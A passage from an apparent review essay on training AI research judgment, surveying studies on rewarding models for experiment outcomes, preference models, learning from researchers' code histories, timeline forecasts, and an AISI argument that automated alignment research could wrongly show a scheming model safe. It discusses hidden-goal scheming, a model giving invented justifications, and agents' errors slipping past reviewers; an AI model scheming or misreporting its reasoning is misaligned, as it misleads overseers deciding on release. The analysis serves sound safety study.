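The lead over GPT-5 nearly disappeared in other fields. Those pairs were harder for GPT-5 too, perhaps because they included near-ties, but the version that answered directly lost 31 points, compared with 15 for GPT-5. That version had probably learned a lot about what works on particular language benchmarks. The third test is more encouraging because it shares no ideas with the training data and covers several domains. However, GPT-4.1 is an older model, and Mule and colleagues report no GPT-5 score on that test.

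The "reason first" version did better on both new tests, but its explanations got worse during training. It sometimes justified a choice by calling one idea "more recent" when neither description contained a date. Its explanations would therefore do little to help a researcher decide whether to trust its choices.

### Learning from new experiments

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* rewarded Qwen3-30B for the results of its own ideas. One task was to lower the loss that a small language model reaches in 25 minutes of training. Another model wrote the code for each idea, and a cluster ran it on eight GPUs. Each round tested 128 ideas in parallel, which takes 1,024 GPUs. If every run had lasted the full 25 minutes, 68 rounds would have used about 29,000 GPU-hours on this one problem.

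The average reward rose, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. In the first round, 51 of the 128 ideas made one of two simple changes, replacing one normalization step with another or averaging the weights from several points in training. By the last round, 119 ideas made one of these changes.

An idea whose code failed earned nothing, which helps explain the loss of variety. The expected reward for an idea is

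$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = q \times r$$

where *q* is the chance that the code runs and *r* is the reward if it does. Suppose a simple idea runs 95% of the time and earns 0.50, while an ambitious one runs half the time and earns 0.60. Their expected rewards are 0.475 and 0.30, so training favors the simple idea. But a researcher who tried 128 ambitious ideas and kept the best would almost certainly end up with 0.60.

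The second task was to improve a method for teaching math to a small model. Average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, still below the original method's 48.0%. Because failed runs counted as zero, some of the rise may have come from proposing ideas that were easier to code. Neither trained model was tested to see whether it had better ideas about any other problem.

Experimental results seemed more useful when a model read them than when they were used to train it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was shown the results of earlier ideas before proposing new ones, with no change to its weights, its best method reached 69.4% on the math task, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course. Sonnet 4.5 is a stronger model than Qwen3-30B, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of training.

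Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, also did not change the model's weights. Their agent proposed 15 candidate programs at each step, and the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, used a knockout tournament to choose which one to run. They tested this method on 20 machine learning tasks and scaled the scores so that 0 is the worst score any agent got and 1 is the best published result.

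Choosing at random gave an average score of 0.684, and letting the model choose raised it to 0.711. When the model could first run pilot experiments of up to five minutes, the score rose to 0.729, even though the pilots used part of the 24-hour budget. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the best, without counting the extra time, gave 0.748. Letting the model choose after running pilots therefore achieved about 70% of the possible gain over random choice.

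Foster and colleagues developed the method on image, video and audio tasks, and the gain held when they tested it on text and tables. The gain was modest, as a run with pilots beat a run without them on the same task about 59% of the time, with a confidence interval that starts just above 50%. In separate tests on pairs of candidates, models that only read the code picked the better one 65% to 67% of the time. GPT-5 was right 79% of the time with five-minute pilots and 84% with four-hour pilots. A short pilot thus helped much more than further thought about the code. Each run also produces scored programs that could later be used to train a judge.

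### Learning from researchers' decisions

Papers usually leave out abandoned attempts. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) recovered some of these from the version histories of research code. A language model grouped small code changes into decisions, such as adding an experiment or replacing part of a method. About 15,000 NeurIPS papers yielded usable histories for 599 projects, with 13,271 decisions in total.

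One study trained Qwen3-8B to predict a research project's next decision from the earlier ones. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 by whether it changed the same part of the project as the actual decision, and in the same way. After Qwen3-8B had learned to imitate the project records, reinforcement learning raised its score on unseen projects from 1.20 to 1.51. All the projects came from one machine learning conference, so this is evidence of transfer to new projects but not to new fields.

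The score measures how closely the model's decisions match the researchers' recorded decisions. The model was rewarded for a match even when researchers later abandoned or replaced the decision, as they did in about 24% of cases. A version history also omits ideas that a researcher rejected before writing any code.

Still, the records contain useful information that papers lack. Gong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write general lessons from 19 projects, then gave those lessons to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Its average score rose from 1.33 to 1.62, while lessons drawn only from finished papers left it at 1.33. GPT-6 Astra also found recurring patterns in the records, including one that deep learning scientists would recognize, which is to build a small problem that isolates each cause when several mechanisms could explain a result.

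### Why the gaps might close

Judgment may improve without special training. The rapid gains on TasteVal, for example, may have come without training in choosing experiments. Tong and colleagues' trained judges also improved with model size. But several leading models scored near chance on TASTE, which is evidence against a simple link between judgment and general ability.

Outcomes are also becoming easier to produce. Kanke has released the results of every experiment the agents in *rTaste* proposed, including those they ranked last. With a limit of 45 minutes each, the final runs of the 412 completed experiments took at most about 300 GPU-hours. Data like these cover rejected ideas, which published papers cannot. They show how an experiment turned out, but someone still has to judge whether its question was worth asking.

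The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", expects the gaps to close very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system would need excellent research judgment. Before the November update, even the group's most bullish author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

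The update was prompted by METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of their "AI 2027" scenario. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had already named the speedup in coding as their favorite basis for forecasting when AI will automate coding. They extrapolate the part of the speedup above 1:

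$$u(t) - 1 = (u_0 - 1)\times 2^{t/d}$$

Here *u*<sub>0</sub> is the speedup today, *t* is the time from now and *d* is the doubling time. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast today and *d* were six months, they would be twice as fast in six months and three times as fast in a year.

A speedup is only indirect evidence about judgment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the group's forecasting model, which has a separate stage for automating research taste after coding is automated. The 2027 forecast therefore depends on research taste being automated soon after coding, and METR's estimate does not measure that.

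### Why they might stay open

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published a different view, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, on the same day as the November forecast. They agree that AI is transformative, but expect human and organizational change, more than AI's capabilities, to limit its effects on society. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

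Training could easily produce such a gap. Verifiable tasks have a built-in training signal, so developers can generate as much practice as their computers allow, while open-ended work gives them only the noisy signals described above. Models did well on TasteVal but produced weak papers in the shadow evaluations, which fits this explanation. Models can still improve at open-ended research while the gap grows, and newer models did much better than older ones on the scientists' 15 open problems.

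### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that agents could produce convincing research that wrongly shows a dangerous model to be safe, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps study the next. The research has to produce a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal.

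Bowkis and colleagues begin from the premise that this estimate depends on judgments that people make badly and cannot easily check. Researchers cannot safely release a powerful model to see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to test substitutes, such as honesty benchmarks, and decide what the results imply. One objection is that scientists have always had flawed judgment and have corrected their errors through further experiments, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that light travels through an "aether". Bowkis and colleagues accept this for many fields, but answer that in alignment the correction might come only after a company has released the dangerous model.

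Bowkis and colleagues also argue that agents' errors will be harder to spot than people's. Training on human approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice, but not the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

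AI reviewers could catch some of what people miss, and in the shadow evaluations they raised most of the experts' objections. But a reviewer trained on the same human judgments as the agent it reviews may miss the same problems.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to repeat one another's errors, because they share weights and training data. A large body of research can then look much stronger than it is. Suppose the probability of scheming is 20% before any research, and ten studies each get a reassuring result that is half as likely if the model is scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds of scheming become

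$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.00024$$

or a probability of about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption with a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the results would look equally reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The odds are then

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\left[0.9\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} + 0.1\right] \approx 0.025$$

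or a probability of about 1 in 41, a hundred times as high. Ten more studies with the same assumption would hardly lower it.

Using varied methods and models from different companies would reduce this overlap, although the models would still have learned from much of the same human writing. Another remedy is to base the estimate on a few key studies, but Bowkis and colleagues reply that people would then have to trust an agent to choose them.

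The remaining premise is that no existing training method reliably solves the problem. Some people expect skill at verifiable tasks to carry over to tasks that are hard to check, as models' good writing might suggest. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge writing, so models had a reliable training signal for it. Another proposal is to break a hard judgment into parts that people can check, for instance by having two models debate a claim. They reply that some parts would still be hard to judge, and that existing methods do not properly combine estimates whose errors are related. They present both as open problems.

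The argument is weaker for most findings in deep learning science, because other researchers can rerun an experiment on a new model, and a false claim about an attention head seldom does serious harm before someone corrects it. The argument is stronger when a company relies on such findings to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Evidence that the two sides read differently

Many observations that might seem to settle the dispute fit both views:

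| Observation | Optimistic reading | Skeptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find fewer errors in agents' papers | Agents make fewer errors | The remaining errors are ones that reviewers miss |
| Several agents reach the same conclusion | They have confirmed it | They share a mistake |
| Models keep improving on TasteVal | Research judgment is improving in general | Models improve where a score guides them |
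| AI speeds up a laboratory's research | Agents are taking over judgment as well as labor | Agents do the checkable work faster while people make the judgments |

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with help from AI agents, tries to find them. Because the number of hidden errors is known, reviewers who find few of them could not conclude that the research is good. Natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones, so the test could still overestimate how well reviewers find errors.

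To test whether judgment about research questions can be trained, researchers would have to have a trained judge compare proposals in a field it had not studied, then carry out the proposals it rejected as well as the ones it chose. Tong et al. and Mule et al. used pairs of published ideas, so somebody had already thought each one worth pursuing. Foster et al. did run rejected candidates, but only on tasks where the question and the scoring method were already fixed.
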